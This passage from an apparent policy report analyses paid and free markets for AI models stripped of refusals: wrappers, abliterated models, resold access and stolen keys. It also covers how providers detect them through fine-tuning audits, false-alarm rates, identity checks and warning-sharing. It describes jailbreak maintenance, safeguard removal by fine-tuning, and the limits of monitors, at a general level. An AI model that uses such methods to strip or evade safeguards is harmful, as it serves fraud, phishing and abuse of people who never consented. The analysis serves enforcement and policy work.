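A free program can remove a model's refusals in minutes, so nobody can charge much for that step alone. Sellers have to offer something that customers still find hard to get. Abliteration.ai charges for the use of computers that can run a very large model. Kriminal packages rented models with web search and dossiers. Other sellers promise anonymity, and Luciferus advertises custom training.

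Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market that fits this reasoning. At the cheap end, criminals mostly use free tools and stolen access to ordinary AI services. Buyers of professional systems can pay thousands of dollars for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits. Rapid7 sells security products and warns that the prices it has seen are volatile, so they are only a rough guide.

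Sellers can also charge for maintenance if their product soon stops working. Crypter sellers sometimes update their software every 24 to 48 hours because antivirus companies keep learning to detect it. Some promise that a disguised file will escape detection for several days, and redo the work for free if it doesn't. Wrapper operators can justify a monthly fee in the same way, since they have to replace jailbreaks that the provider has blocked.

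The comparison with crypters is much weaker for stripped models, because they need no such maintenance and customers can copy them for free. A seller who wants monthly payments is better off renting out a stripped model than selling it.

### Why buyers end up with bad sellers

Buyers usually cannot check a service before they pay, and a criminal who receives nothing has little recourse in court. The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after an American word for bad used cars, explains how this can affect a market.

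The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good, but a buyer does not. Suppose that owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of $1,000, all the owners are willing to sell. The average car is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will offer no more than $750. Owners who value their cars at more than that then withdraw. The average value to the remaining owners is $375, so buyers lower their offer to about $560, and more owners withdraw. In the end nobody trades, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

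This is adverse selection, in which bad sellers drive out good ones. Akerlof points out that the harm from dishonesty therefore includes the destruction of honest business as well as the money that cheats take. Fraudsters in criminal markets have a further advantage because they can charge as little as they like, as *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) notes, while sellers with a real product have costs to cover.

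In 2009, Herley and Florêncio of Microsoft applied Akerlof's argument to chat channels where criminals traded stolen credit card numbers. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, they describe fraud by "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing, as a tax on every purchase. They wondered why anyone would sell a card number for a few dollars when thieves steal an average of $350 from each card they misuse. If banks stop 90% of attempts, a genuine number is worth $35 to the buyer. If buyers pay $3.50 and insist on doubling their money, only a fifth of the numbers can be genuine, and rippers must be selling the rest.

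The 80% figure is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption about how many attempts banks stop. If banks stopped 98% of attempts, a genuine number would be worth $7, and a price of $3.50 would make sense even if every seller were honest. Still, a low price can be a sign that buyers expect fraud.

Someone considering a criminal AI service can apply the same reasoning. Suppose the product costs $50 and is worth $200 if it is real. If the share of honest sellers is *h*, the buyer can expect to receive 200 × *h* dollars' worth, so the purchase makes sense only if *h* is at least 25%. If the buyer also values the risk of exposure as a $20 loss, at least 35% of sellers must be honest.

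Free alternatives make buyers more demanding. A buyer who values a real product at $200 gains only $100 from it if a free model is worth $100 to them, so paying $50 makes sense only if at least half of sellers are honest. If the free model is worth $160, the product adds only $40 and is not worth $50 even from a seller the buyer trusts completely.

In 2023, Lin and colleagues paid for ten criminal chatbots, and three sellers delivered nothing. Much of what the other seven delivered was poor, so fewer than seven supplied something worth the price.

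Buyers can test a chatbot more easily than a stolen card number, because anyone can ask it a question and see whether it refuses. Judging whether its answer is correct is harder, especially for beginners, who buy partly because they lack the knowledge to check.

Once a customer has paid, the seller can also cut costs by switching to a weaker model. This is moral hazard, because the seller acts against the customer's interest in a way the customer cannot see. One reseller that Zhang and colleagues tested charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of a small open-weight model that costs much less to run.

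### How buyers protect themselves

Trials are the simplest protection for customers. Some crypter sellers disguise a file or two for free to attract customers, and Kriminal has a free plan. A trial is especially useful for a chatbot, but the seller can switch to a worse model afterward, and customers can't tell from a trial what happens to their requests.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Moderators on Exploit urge members to use it, and they sometimes close a seller's thread until the seller pays a deposit, usually $500 to $1,500. A deposit deters cheating only if the seller stands to lose more than cheating would bring in. At $50 a customer, a seller can recover a $1,500 deposit by cheating 30 people. Escrow also suits a single delivery better than a subscription, whose quality may decline months after the payment. Escrow doesn't protect people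 who find Kriminal through Google and pay on its website.

A seller's reputation is supposed to deter fraud by being worth more than the profit from cheating. New crypter sellers offer free work to established forum members in return for reviews. But a dishonest seller can invent reviews, or abandon a bad name and return under a new one. Sophos describes two accounts, both new to these markets, that sold access to AI models and quickly won endorsements from other members. Those endorsements may have been sincere, but a buyer who didn't know the members could not tell.

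Akerlof saw brand names as another remedy, because customers can punish a company by not buying from it again. This works only if somebody controls the name. Anyone can call a product WormGPT, so buyers learn almost nothing from the name, and a seller who damages its reputation shares the loss with every other seller who uses it. According to Rapid7, many such brands exist only briefly, and some sellers change names after their service fails.

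Some resellers of mainstream models now display badges to claim that their models have passed verification. Zhang and colleagues could not verify such claims, and a dishonest seller can display a badge as easily as an honest one. Independent testing websites have also appeared and are more useful, though a seller may still change the model after the test.

Buying repeatedly from the same seller is probably the strongest protection against fraud. Buyers who find an honest seller can go back instead of risking a stranger, and the seller has future payments to lose. Herley and Florêncio argue that this divides criminals into those with reliable partners, who avoid most fraud, and newcomers, who have to deal with strangers and lose money to them. Jeannot and colleagues likewise find that people who buy a crypter only once are especially exposed to fraudulent sellers. Beginners who want an AI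 to make up for their lack of skill are therefore likely to get the worst service.

### What upstream providers can expect from intermediaries

An upstream provider has a similar problem with its own customers, because those who plan to break its terms have a strong incentive to look ordinary when they open an account.

The provider also earns money from customers who break its rules, which could give it a reason not to look closely, but a small wrapper brings in very little. If all 18,400 messages that Kriminal advertised went to Grok, at the earlier estimate of 1.8 cents each, xAI would have received about $330, which is too little for a large AI company to protect an account. The company probably either did not notice or thought such a small customer was not worth investigating.

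A provider's incentives depend on who pays for the use. If a key is stolen, its owner may refuse to pay, so the provider has to satisfy a customer and may have to cancel the bill. The owner may also lose more than money. Rapid7 points out that a business's AI account can contain source code, legal drafts and customers' data. Resellers who exploit free offers cost the provider money directly. According to The Hacker News, Poison Claude advertised that it used Amazon's $100 credit for new accounts. If that is true, Amazon paid for the discount and has a clear reason to stop the practice.

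Providers have the weakest incentive to act when an intermediary pays full price and the harm falls on outsiders. People who receive phishing emails, or whose photographs end up on a nudify site, have no contract with the companies involved. Their losses cost providers nothing unless a law, a lawsuit or bad publicity changes that. Relying on providers' commercial interest alone is therefore risky, even though that interest works fairly well against stolen keys.

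The operators of these services also have limited trust in their own suppliers, because an operator can lose its model, website or payment service without warning. Operators who expect this have less reason to invest in a good product or a lasting reputation, and more reason to collect subscriptions while they can.

### How users and intermediaries shift responsibility

When something goes wrong, the user and the intermediary can blame each other. The operator of a model without refusals can say it supplied a general tool and the user chose what to ask. The user can say the operator advertised the service for that purpose and produced the harmful content on its own computers. A provider further up the chain can say its terms forbade all of this.

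Each of these claims may be partly true. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the companies and people involved in supplying an AI system differ in how well they can prevent misuse. The user knows the purpose of a request. The operator can see the request but may have to guess its purpose, and the original developer may never learn of either. If they all expect to pass the blame to someone else, they have little reason to take care. Abliteration.ai's optional controls, for example, leave the choice of restrictions to its customers, including those who want none.

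Keeping no records protects users from a leak and spares the operator from handing users' requests to the police. But it also leaves a careful operator with little proof of how it behaved, and an innocent user with no record of what they asked. An operator that secretly keeps records can use them to bargain with investigators or threaten users. Users have little reason to count on an operator's loyalty, since members of Storm-2139 gave Microsoft information about one another soon after the lawsuit became public.

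Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to shift blame by holding both the buyer and the seller responsible. Britain has done this for fake nude images, with one offence for requesting an image and another for supplying the tool.

### What would make each business unprofitable

The suppliers earn their rewards in different ways, so no single measure would hurt all of them. In the table, "principal" means the party that relies on another's conduct.

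| Case | Principals | What they cannot see | What rewards the supplier | What would make supply unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Users; Microsoft, which relies on customers to control their keys | Users: how long a key will work. Microsoft: who is really using it | Users' fees, while the keys' owners bear the cost | Microsoft cancelling keys faster than thieves can replace them |
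| Kriminal | Subscribers; xAI | Subscribers: the model and the operators' records. xAI: who the subscribers are | The difference between subscriptions and the cost of rented models | Repeated loss of model accounts, or equally good free models |
| Luciferus | Subscribers | The model, its quality and the operators' records | Subscriptions and perhaps custom training | Good free models that run on ordinary computers |
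| Transfer stations | Customers; Anthropic and other providers | Customers: the model and the operator's records. Providers: the real user | The difference between customers' payments and the cost of accounts; perhaps sales of records | Accounts closing before they have earned back their cost, or affordable official access |
| Nudify sites | Customers; hosting and payment companies | Customers: what happens to uploaded photographs. Suppliers: sometimes the site's purpose | Payments for pictures | Losing ways to take payment and advertise |
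| Free stripped models | Users | Damage to the model's abilities | Mostly reputation, with some grants and commissions | Very little, since most suppliers do not seek a profit |
| Abliteration.ai | Customers; the company, which relies on them to obey the law | Customers: whether it keeps its privacy promises. The company: how they use the answers | Fees for use of the model | Legal costs, or lawful customers leaving |

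Enforcement that raises costs can close a business that needs to make a profit. It has much less effect on hobbyists who publish models with the safeguards removed, because they weren't making a profit. Higher costs for paid services may even bring these hobbyists a larger audience.

### Whether distrust limits the trade

Distrust probably limits the sale of criminal chatbots. Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access on forums, which is what one would expect if people doubted the products were worth paying for. The researchers also describe cybercrime as a harsh environment for new businesses, which have no outside investors and little protection from predatory competitors.

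Distrust has not prevented a large trade in resold access to Claude through transfer stations. Customers can buy small amounts, see at once whether the service works, and leave if it gets worse. Many are programmers who can tell good code from bad. They also want something they cannot easily buy from Anthropic, so they may tolerate a seller they would otherwise avoid. The evidence from card markets therefore applies better to criminal chatbots than to transfer stations.

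When distrust does stop people from buying, some will turn to free stripped models, where a bad download wastes time rather than money. If they would otherwise have used a wrapper around a closed model, that model's provider can no longer observe or block them. Misuse may therefore fall less than sales of criminal chatbots do.

### Whether to make these markets less trustworthy

Some researchers have suggested sabotaging criminal markets, and Herley and Florêncio discuss a proposal to flood card markets with worthless numbers. If a genuine number costs its seller $1 and is worth $1.50 to a buyer, the two can trade. If the police offer one worthless number for every genuine one, the average value to a buyer falls to 75 cents, and honest sellers can't cover their costs. But Herley and Florêncio observe that criminals were already cheating each other this way, so the police might not add much.

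*How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of sabotage in an online experiment. The 392 paid volunteers traded for 20 rounds in markets of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers rated them after each purchase. In some markets, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer did not know that the researchers were responsible. In others, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced with a different, random one.

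Over the last ten rounds, participants in markets with failed deliveries achieved 70% less of the possible gains from trade than those in undisturbed markets, and sellers earned 63% less. Part of this loss came directly from the missing goods, but buyers also became less willing to buy. False ratings had no measurable effect, perhaps because buyers tended to return to sellers they already knew.

Failed deliveries also helped the largest seller, whose share of sales averaged 59%, compared with 41% in undisturbed markets. The chance of disappointing every customer in a round was 20% for a seller with one sale and 4% for a seller with two. Police may find fewer, larger sellers easier to watch, but those sellers may also become more capable.

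Disruption may already be favouring large suppliers of Claude access, as it did in the experiment, because Anthropic's account closures hurt people who buy single accounts more than they hurt transfer stations with large pools of accounts.

However, the experiment simplifies these markets. Its participants were not criminals, no new sellers could enter, and nobody could change names after cheating. Buyers also had no free substitute outside the market, whereas stripped models are often free, which leaves no paid delivery to interrupt.

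Gallo and colleagues also raise the ethical problem that authorities who disrupt a market without closing it allow some crimes to continue, even if they reduce crime overall. This would be especially hard to defend for nudify sites, where each successful order harms someone who never agreed to take part. Disrupting transfer stations raises a different problem, because many of the buyers who would lose money are students and programmers doing ordinary work.

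Cancelling stolen keys and closing fraudulent accounts are easier to justify than planting fake sellers or reviews. The provider has a right to withdraw its own service, and any loss of trust between buyers and sellers is a side effect.

Accurate publicity could reduce demand without deceiving anyone. Herley and Florêncio argue that exaggerated reports of criminal profits attract newcomers, who earn little but still cause a great deal of harm. Reports that portray every new criminal chatbot as a powerful weapon may similarly attract buyers. Reporting how often these products fail, or revealing that one is only Grok with extra instructions, gives potential customers a reason not to buy. Some will look for a better tool instead, so publicity is likely to work best on people who were only mildly interested.

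## Who could detect these services, and at what cost

A company can't close a fraudulent account until someone finds it. Intermediaries depend on several upstream providers, and each sees a different part of the business, as Kriminal's suppliers did. Some providers could notice an intermediary from their ordinary records, while others would have to search for one.

### What each company can see

| Company | What it can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
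|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Requests, answers, amount of use, payment details, internet addresses | The person behind a reseller's or wrapper's account |
| Fine-tuning service | Training data, the model before and after training, later use if the model stays on its machines | What customers do with a model they take away |
| Inference provider | Requests to the open-weight models it runs, if it chooses to keep them | Why a customer wants the answer |
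| Cloud company | Who rents a machine, how they pay, how much computing and traffic they use | The requests that people send to a model on that machine |
| Model-hosting site | Files, descriptions, uploaders, download counts | Anything that happens after a download |
| Payment firm | The merchant, the amounts, refunds and complaints | What the customer received |
| Advertising or app platform | Advertisements, app descriptions, and the accounts that submitted them | What a seller shows customers but hides from reviewers |

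Developers of closed models can see the most, because every request passes through their machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI documented about their services in May 2026. All four count the tokens in each request and can link requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but lets approved customers exclude the content of their requests. Google's standard retention period is 90 days, or 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated classifiers look for violations, and the company may log a customer's prompts when the classifiers find something suspicious.

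According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

This procedure could punish a lawful business for the behaviour of one of its users. OpenAI therefore lets businesses attach a code to each request that distinguishes their users without naming them, so that it can block one user without blocking the rest. It recommends these codes but does not require them, so an intermediary can leave them out. An intermediary can also give a blocked customer a new code. If OpenAI made the codes compulsory, a reseller could still invent a believable set of users, though this would take more work. OpenAI also says it currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology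 and chemistry, so they may do little against a wrapper used mainly to write phishing emails.

Ansari examined 20 methods of monitoring and controlling how people use models, and found that large providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. But the methods work reliably only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially capable. For example, Ansari judged authenticated accounts relevant to six of 12 types of adversary (three levels of capability in each of four roles) and adequate against two. These findings are largely one researcher's judgements, though a second rater scored seven of the methods for readiness and gave five of them the same score as Ansari.

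Inference providers could monitor open-weight models in much the same way, but they can also choose to store no requests, as Abliteration.ai does. Ansari describes a possible compromise. Many large models consist of "experts", parts that each handle some of the work, and a provider could record which parts a request activates. This record would probably indicate the kind of task, and the provider would not have to keep the text. None of the four companies offers such records to customers, and Ansari thinks they could be two or three years away. The records might distinguish programming from conversation, but they would probably not reveal a customer's purpose.

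A cloud company that only rents out the machine can detect less, because a model with its safeguards removed and thousands of customers uses computing power in much the same way as a lawful chatbot of the same size. Unless the company inspects what its customer is running, it has to rely on complaints, payment problems and published research.

Hosting sites have the models and can test them. For now, they can find many stripped models without testing, since ThreatDown found thousands by searching for five labels. If the sites banned models with those labels, publishers would drop the labels, and the sites would have to test uploads for missing refusals. Such a test would show that a model answers dangerous requests, but not why somebody published it. Hugging Face has mostly acted on users' reports instead.

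Payment firms and advertising platforms can see much of how these services do business, though little of the AI itself. A payment firm can notice that several websites pay into one account, or that many customers want their money back. An advertising platform can follow an advertisement to the page it links to. These companies' rules already cause nudify sites some trouble, but sellers can hide the real product from reviewers, so visiting it unannounced is probably the most useful check these companies can make.

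### How fine-tuning services check their customers

A fine-tuning service receives more evidence than a company that only answers requests, because the customer must hand over training data. The service also gives the customer more power over the model. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that they had undone GPT-3.5's safeguards through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20.

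OpenAI and Microsoft now check the data and the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, and the company blocks any model that fails too many tests in one category. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic screening of the data, followed by simulated conversations with the new model. Customers cannot change the thresholds for these checks, even if they have arranged different filters for ordinary use. Both companies tell rejected customers which categories they failed. Honest customers need this information to correct a mistake, but it can also help someone learn what will pass.

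Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its evaluations and stores no training data for them. This protects customers' secrets, but the evaluation leaves almost nothing to compare when a rejected customer returns with a slightly different dataset.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, appears to leave itself more discretion. It opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to general use in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Its *Service Terms of Use* give it "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" what customers do and the content they supply. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing a model's safeguards to do something else that the policy prohibits, so removing them for lawful research seems to be allowed. That is reasonable,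 but the company has to judge a customer's purpose to enforce the rule.

OpenAI has meanwhile restricted who can fine-tune its models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it. Since July 2, it has been open only to customers who have run a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. OpenAI does not present these restrictions as a security measure, but they keep out intermediaries with new accounts. They may also send lawful customers to services that fine-tune open-weight models. If those customers can download the finished model, nobody can monitor what they do with it.

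*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that checks on single training or usage examples are fundamentally limited in how well they can prevent misuse of fine-tuning. Checking whole accounts would also let a provider see connections between examples, and between a model's training and its later use. The provider might notice that several accounts with the same payment card are training similar models, or that a model supposedly trained for customer service is answering questions about malware. An intermediary can make this harder by spreading the work across accounts that look unrelated.

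In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI agent that audits a whole training job. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and design its own tests. It audited eight models that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, it detected the misbehaving models in 56.2% of audits, at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models. An agent that could only run a standard list of harmful questions detected them in 19.4% of audits.

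This improves on screening that had missed these models entirely, but the 1% comes from a small sample. The agent audited five harmless models 20 times each, so 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with all its tools detected only 6.2%, although a version with fewer tools detected 45.3%. A provider would need to test the agent on many more ordinary customers before letting it block anyone.

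### Why most alarms can be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it can overwhelm a provider with many honest customers. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts and that intermediaries run 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90% of the intermediaries and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 900 intermediaries and 9,990 other customers, so the share of flags that are right is:

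900 / (900 + 9,990) = about 8%

If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of these 10,890 accounts, the work would take 3,630 hours, or roughly a year for two people. A provider that closed the accounts without a review would lose 11 innocent customers for every intermediary it removed.

A second check can change this greatly, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the detector. In the table, both second checks catch 90% of the intermediaries that the detector has flagged.

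| Method | Intermediaries flagged | Other customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Second check with an independent 1% false-alarm rate | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| Second check that clears only half of the innocent customers | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Better detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, no second check | 900 | 999 | 47% |

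The third row describes a realistic danger. A lawful company that serves thousands of people through one account may look suspicious both because of its heavy use and because its requests come from many different users, so two tests of traffic are likely to flag the same innocent company. A visit to its website would provide a different kind of evidence. But even the independent second check misses 90 more intermediaries, bringing the total missed to 190.

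The same problem applies to fine-tuning. If 20 of 10,000 training jobs were malicious, an auditor with the error rates that Egler and colleagues measured would flag about 11 of them, along with about 100 benign jobs.

Customers have already complained about mistakes. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says the company rejected a dataset in which its own moderation tool had found nothing wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset failed OpenAI's checks after previously passing them, and the reply says OpenAI has rolled out an update to prevent this. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that needed violent examples to build a classifier. It had permission to change its filters, but Microsoft's check still rejected the training file because of 70 such examples.

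These reports come from the customers themselves and do not show how often such errors happen. Some errors may be hard to avoid, as in the Azure case, because people who build software to detect harmful material have to train it on harmful material.

A provider can limit the harm to innocent customers by matching its response to its confidence. OpenAI sometimes runs additional checks before answering, which makes a customer wait a few seconds, whereas closing an account can stop a business from working. At 8% accuracy, a flag justifies a delay or a closer look, but not closing the account.

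### Identity checks for AI and cloud customers

An identity check can provide the independent evidence that a detector lacks, and it need not apply to every user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently from the chip company Nvidia, that lists identity checks for users who need a lot of output, along with limits on how many requests they can make. The assessment found little evidence that the framework's measures would be sufficient. Resellers can stay below a request limit by spreading their traffic over many accounts.

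An identity document can show that an account belongs to a real person in Indonesia, but not who types the requests. Still, if a provider links many accounts to one document and rejects that document after a violation, an intermediary has to keep finding new people. The check then works mainly by raising the cost of replacing an account.

The US government has also considered making cloud companies check identities. President Trump signed an executive order for this on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), an alert by the law firm Wiley, noted that the order could expand the government's ability to track users of internet services.

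Three years later, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out computing power, storage and networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* announced the rules on January 29, 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that these companies would have to verify their customers' identities and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or forbid service to particular foreign customers or countries.

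As far as public records show, the proposal never became a final, binding rule. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

If the rule took effect, it could help investigators trace foreign customers who rent American servers for relays or hosted models. It would be less useful for detecting them, because the operator of a transfer station can present a valid document and rent an ordinary server. It would also exclude customers who rent from a foreign company outside its scope.

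A newer American rule requires some checks, but for a different purpose. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for certain advanced chips when suppliers know the chips will give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese or from other listed countries. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that companies may need to know more about their customers' customers.

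A provider would need to look past its direct customer to recognise a reseller. But the rule is aimed at very large amounts of computing, and a relay that only forwards requests to Claude needs almost none. So although the rule may affect who can run the largest models, it is unlikely to help providers find many small intermediaries.

### Programmes that give verified users fewer refusals

Customers find identity checks more attractive when they get something in return. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security professionals a less restrictive service if they prove who they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses their most sensitive abilities. In April 2026, OpenAI announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *OpenAI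 expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that users at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for defensive work with fewer restrictions.

Such a programme competes with sellers of models that have had their safeguards removed. A tester who needs a working example of an attack no longer has to choose between a mainstream model that refuses and a model from an unknown seller that may be worse. OpenAI has a similar programme for life scientists, and Anthropic lets some customers in sensitive fields apply for adjusted safeguards. If many lawful customers moved to these programmes, companies such as Abliteration.ai would lose some of the professionals they advertise to, and it would be easier to tell what their remaining customers want. There seem to be no published figures on whether this has happened.

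The programmes also create accounts especially valuable to thieves. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must pass a government ID check and that, since September 1, 2026, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret held on a physical device. Members without one return to standard access. The passkey requirement makes a stolen password far less useful to a reseller, but a verified member can still deliberately share access, so the provider still has to monitor how members use the model.

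Many customers of intermediaries would gain nothing from these programmes. A security programme does not help a novelist whose requests a chatbot refuses, or a programmer in a country where the provider offers no service. Some testers are students or freelancers who may struggle to prove they do security work. Others do not want a company to connect their name to their questions. Verified access is therefore most likely to reduce demand from established professionals, and least likely to reduce it from criminals and people who want privacy.

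### Sharing warnings between companies

When one provider closes an intermediary's account, the intermediary can open another elsewhere. Warning other providers could prevent this, particularly if several companies hold different pieces of evidence. Some companies already share what they find. Team Cymru, for example, gave AI providers the addresses of relays.

The most useful warnings are usually technical. A provider could share the internet address of a relay, the web address of a shop, or a distinctive block of instructions that a wrapper adds to requests. Other companies could then search their own records for these details, and no one would need to circulate customers' conversations.

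Names and payment details are riskier to share. If the provider in the earlier calculation sent its unchecked list to its competitors, it would report 9,990 innocent customers as possible intermediaries. A customer could lose access to several services because of one mistake and might never find out who made it. A warning should therefore state the evidence and expire unless somebody renews it, and the receiving company should make its own decision. The affected customer also needs a way to appeal.

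Competition law also often restricts agreements among rivals about whom they will serve, and AI companies could use a shared blacklist to exclude a cheap reseller or a competing developer. With distillation, it is hard to distinguish legitimate blocking from excluding a rival, because the people an AI provider most wants to stop may also be its competitors. Sharing a fact, such as the address of a relay that uses stolen cards, is easier to defend than agreeing to refuse a customer.

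Sharing information with the government raises separate privacy questions. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required cloud companies to report certain foreign customers who might be training a powerful model. The digital-rights group CDT supported the proposal's aim, but CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argued that the reporting requirement conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. This US privacy law forbids companies to disclose some customer information to the government without a subpoena or other legal process. A company can avoid much of this conflict by preserving its evidence and waiting for a lawful request, although this is slower.

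### Test purchases and market surveys

People outside these companies can see the whole product as a customer does, which most upstream providers can't. They can read the advertisement, buy access and test the answers. Much of what is known about criminal chatbots and transfer stations comes from such work, and it can be cheap. For example, fifty one-month subscriptions to Kriminal's lowest-priced plan would cost about $650.

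Test purchases would be especially effective if the model's provider made them. The provider could subscribe to a suspicious wrapper, send a harmless request that contains a unique phrase, and search its own logs for that phrase. A match would identify the account behind the wrapper with very little risk of a false alarm. If the seller used a pool of accounts, the provider could repeat the test to find more of them. This works only if the provider runs the model itself and stores the text of requests.

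Outsiders without access to the logs have a harder time identifying the model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) discusses models that appear on developer platforms without their makers' names. None of users' roughly 300 attempts to get such models to reveal their identity produced a credible answer. Investigators therefore need evidence that a seller cannot easily fake, such as technical traces left by the system that serves the model. A match gives a provider reason to check its records, but it would be weak grounds for closing an account without further evidence.

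Market surveys can also guide enforcement. If researchers recorded prices, suppliers and closures every month, they could see whether a new identity check made access more expensive or merely changed where people bought it. One-off studies are poor evidence of this because each counts different things. Surveys miss private sales, and a seller who recognises an investigator can refuse to deal, as one did with Lin and colleagues. Buying also gives sellers money, and investigators should not order some products, such as fake nude images.

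### Costs for people who have done nothing wrong

Looking for patterns across accounts means examining mostly innocent people. Their requests may include medical questions, legal problems or a company's unpublished work, and a log that helps find an intermediary can also leak or attract a government's interest. Henderson and colleagues warn that better protection for fine-tuning may involve automated inspection of all customers' data. Ansari observes that monitoring each request intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a training run. Providers could reduce the intrusion by checking usage volume and payment links first and reading text only when these raise suspicion, but they would then miss people who ask a few dangerous questions from an ordinary-looking account.

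Identity records can also be exposed in a breach. CDT pointed out that the cloud proposal would make companies store foreign customers' addresses, payment details and the time of each access for long periods. Even American customers would have to provide information showing that they were American. Keeping fewer records would limit the damage from a breach, but it would also leave companies with less information to give investigators.

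Such rules would burden small firms more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which responded to the proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represents cloud, hosting and domain companies, most of them small or medium-sized. If an identity system costs $100,000 a year to run, a company with a million customers would pay 10 cents per customer, while one with 1,000 would pay $100. Applying the rules only above a certain size would spare small firms, but intermediaries would then know which firms to use.

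People in poorer countries are similarly disadvantaged because they are more likely to lack an accepted document or bank card, and some cannot easily afford the device that a stricter login requires. Providers could accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a university or employer, or a long record of ordinary use. These alternatives take staff time and are open to fraud, but without them a check can exclude a capable security researcher more effectively than it excludes a reseller who buys identities in bulk.

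Finally, monitoring closed models could displace the risk by encouraging people to run models stripped of safeguards at home, where no provider sees what they do. Those who leave include lawful users who object to surveillance, and their subscriptions can help pay for hosted services that keep no records. Ansari cites Gomes' similar argument that restricting open-weight models without controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

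Switching to open-weight models still has drawbacks for someone planning harm. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and most people cannot run the largest open-weight models on their own machines. Monitoring closed models can therefore keep the newest abilities away from some intermediaries for a while, but the benefit shrinks whenever a comparable open-weight model becomes available on a service that does not screen its users.

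## What the law asks of those who modify or host models

Abliteration.ai rents out a large model that does not refuse requests. It has no robust identity checks, and it does not seem to be breaking any law in California, where it operates. Most AI rules bind the company that trains a model. They require much less of someone who later removes its safeguards, or of a company that runs the modified model for paying customers.

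In March 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford set out three ways to deal with this gap. Lawmakers can regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to limit what others do to their models, or rely on guidance and ordinary liability law without passing new rules. They can also combine these approaches.

### Three options, and how each fares against a rule-breaker

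Rules for modifiers could require them to register, document their changes, test the altered model, replace any safeguards they damaged and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Careful firms would know their legal obligations, and even a simple register would show the authorities who is modifying models. But Hugging Face alone has reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them altered versions of others. Applying the rules to everyone who modifies a model would overwhelm a regulator and burden small firms most. Modifiers may also be unable to judge the risk, since they often know little about how the original developer trained the model.

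An anonymous seller will not register, but the rules would still make it easier to prosecute a company with a known address. The authorities would only have to prove that the company had removed safeguards without registering, without having to find a crime that the model had helped someone commit.

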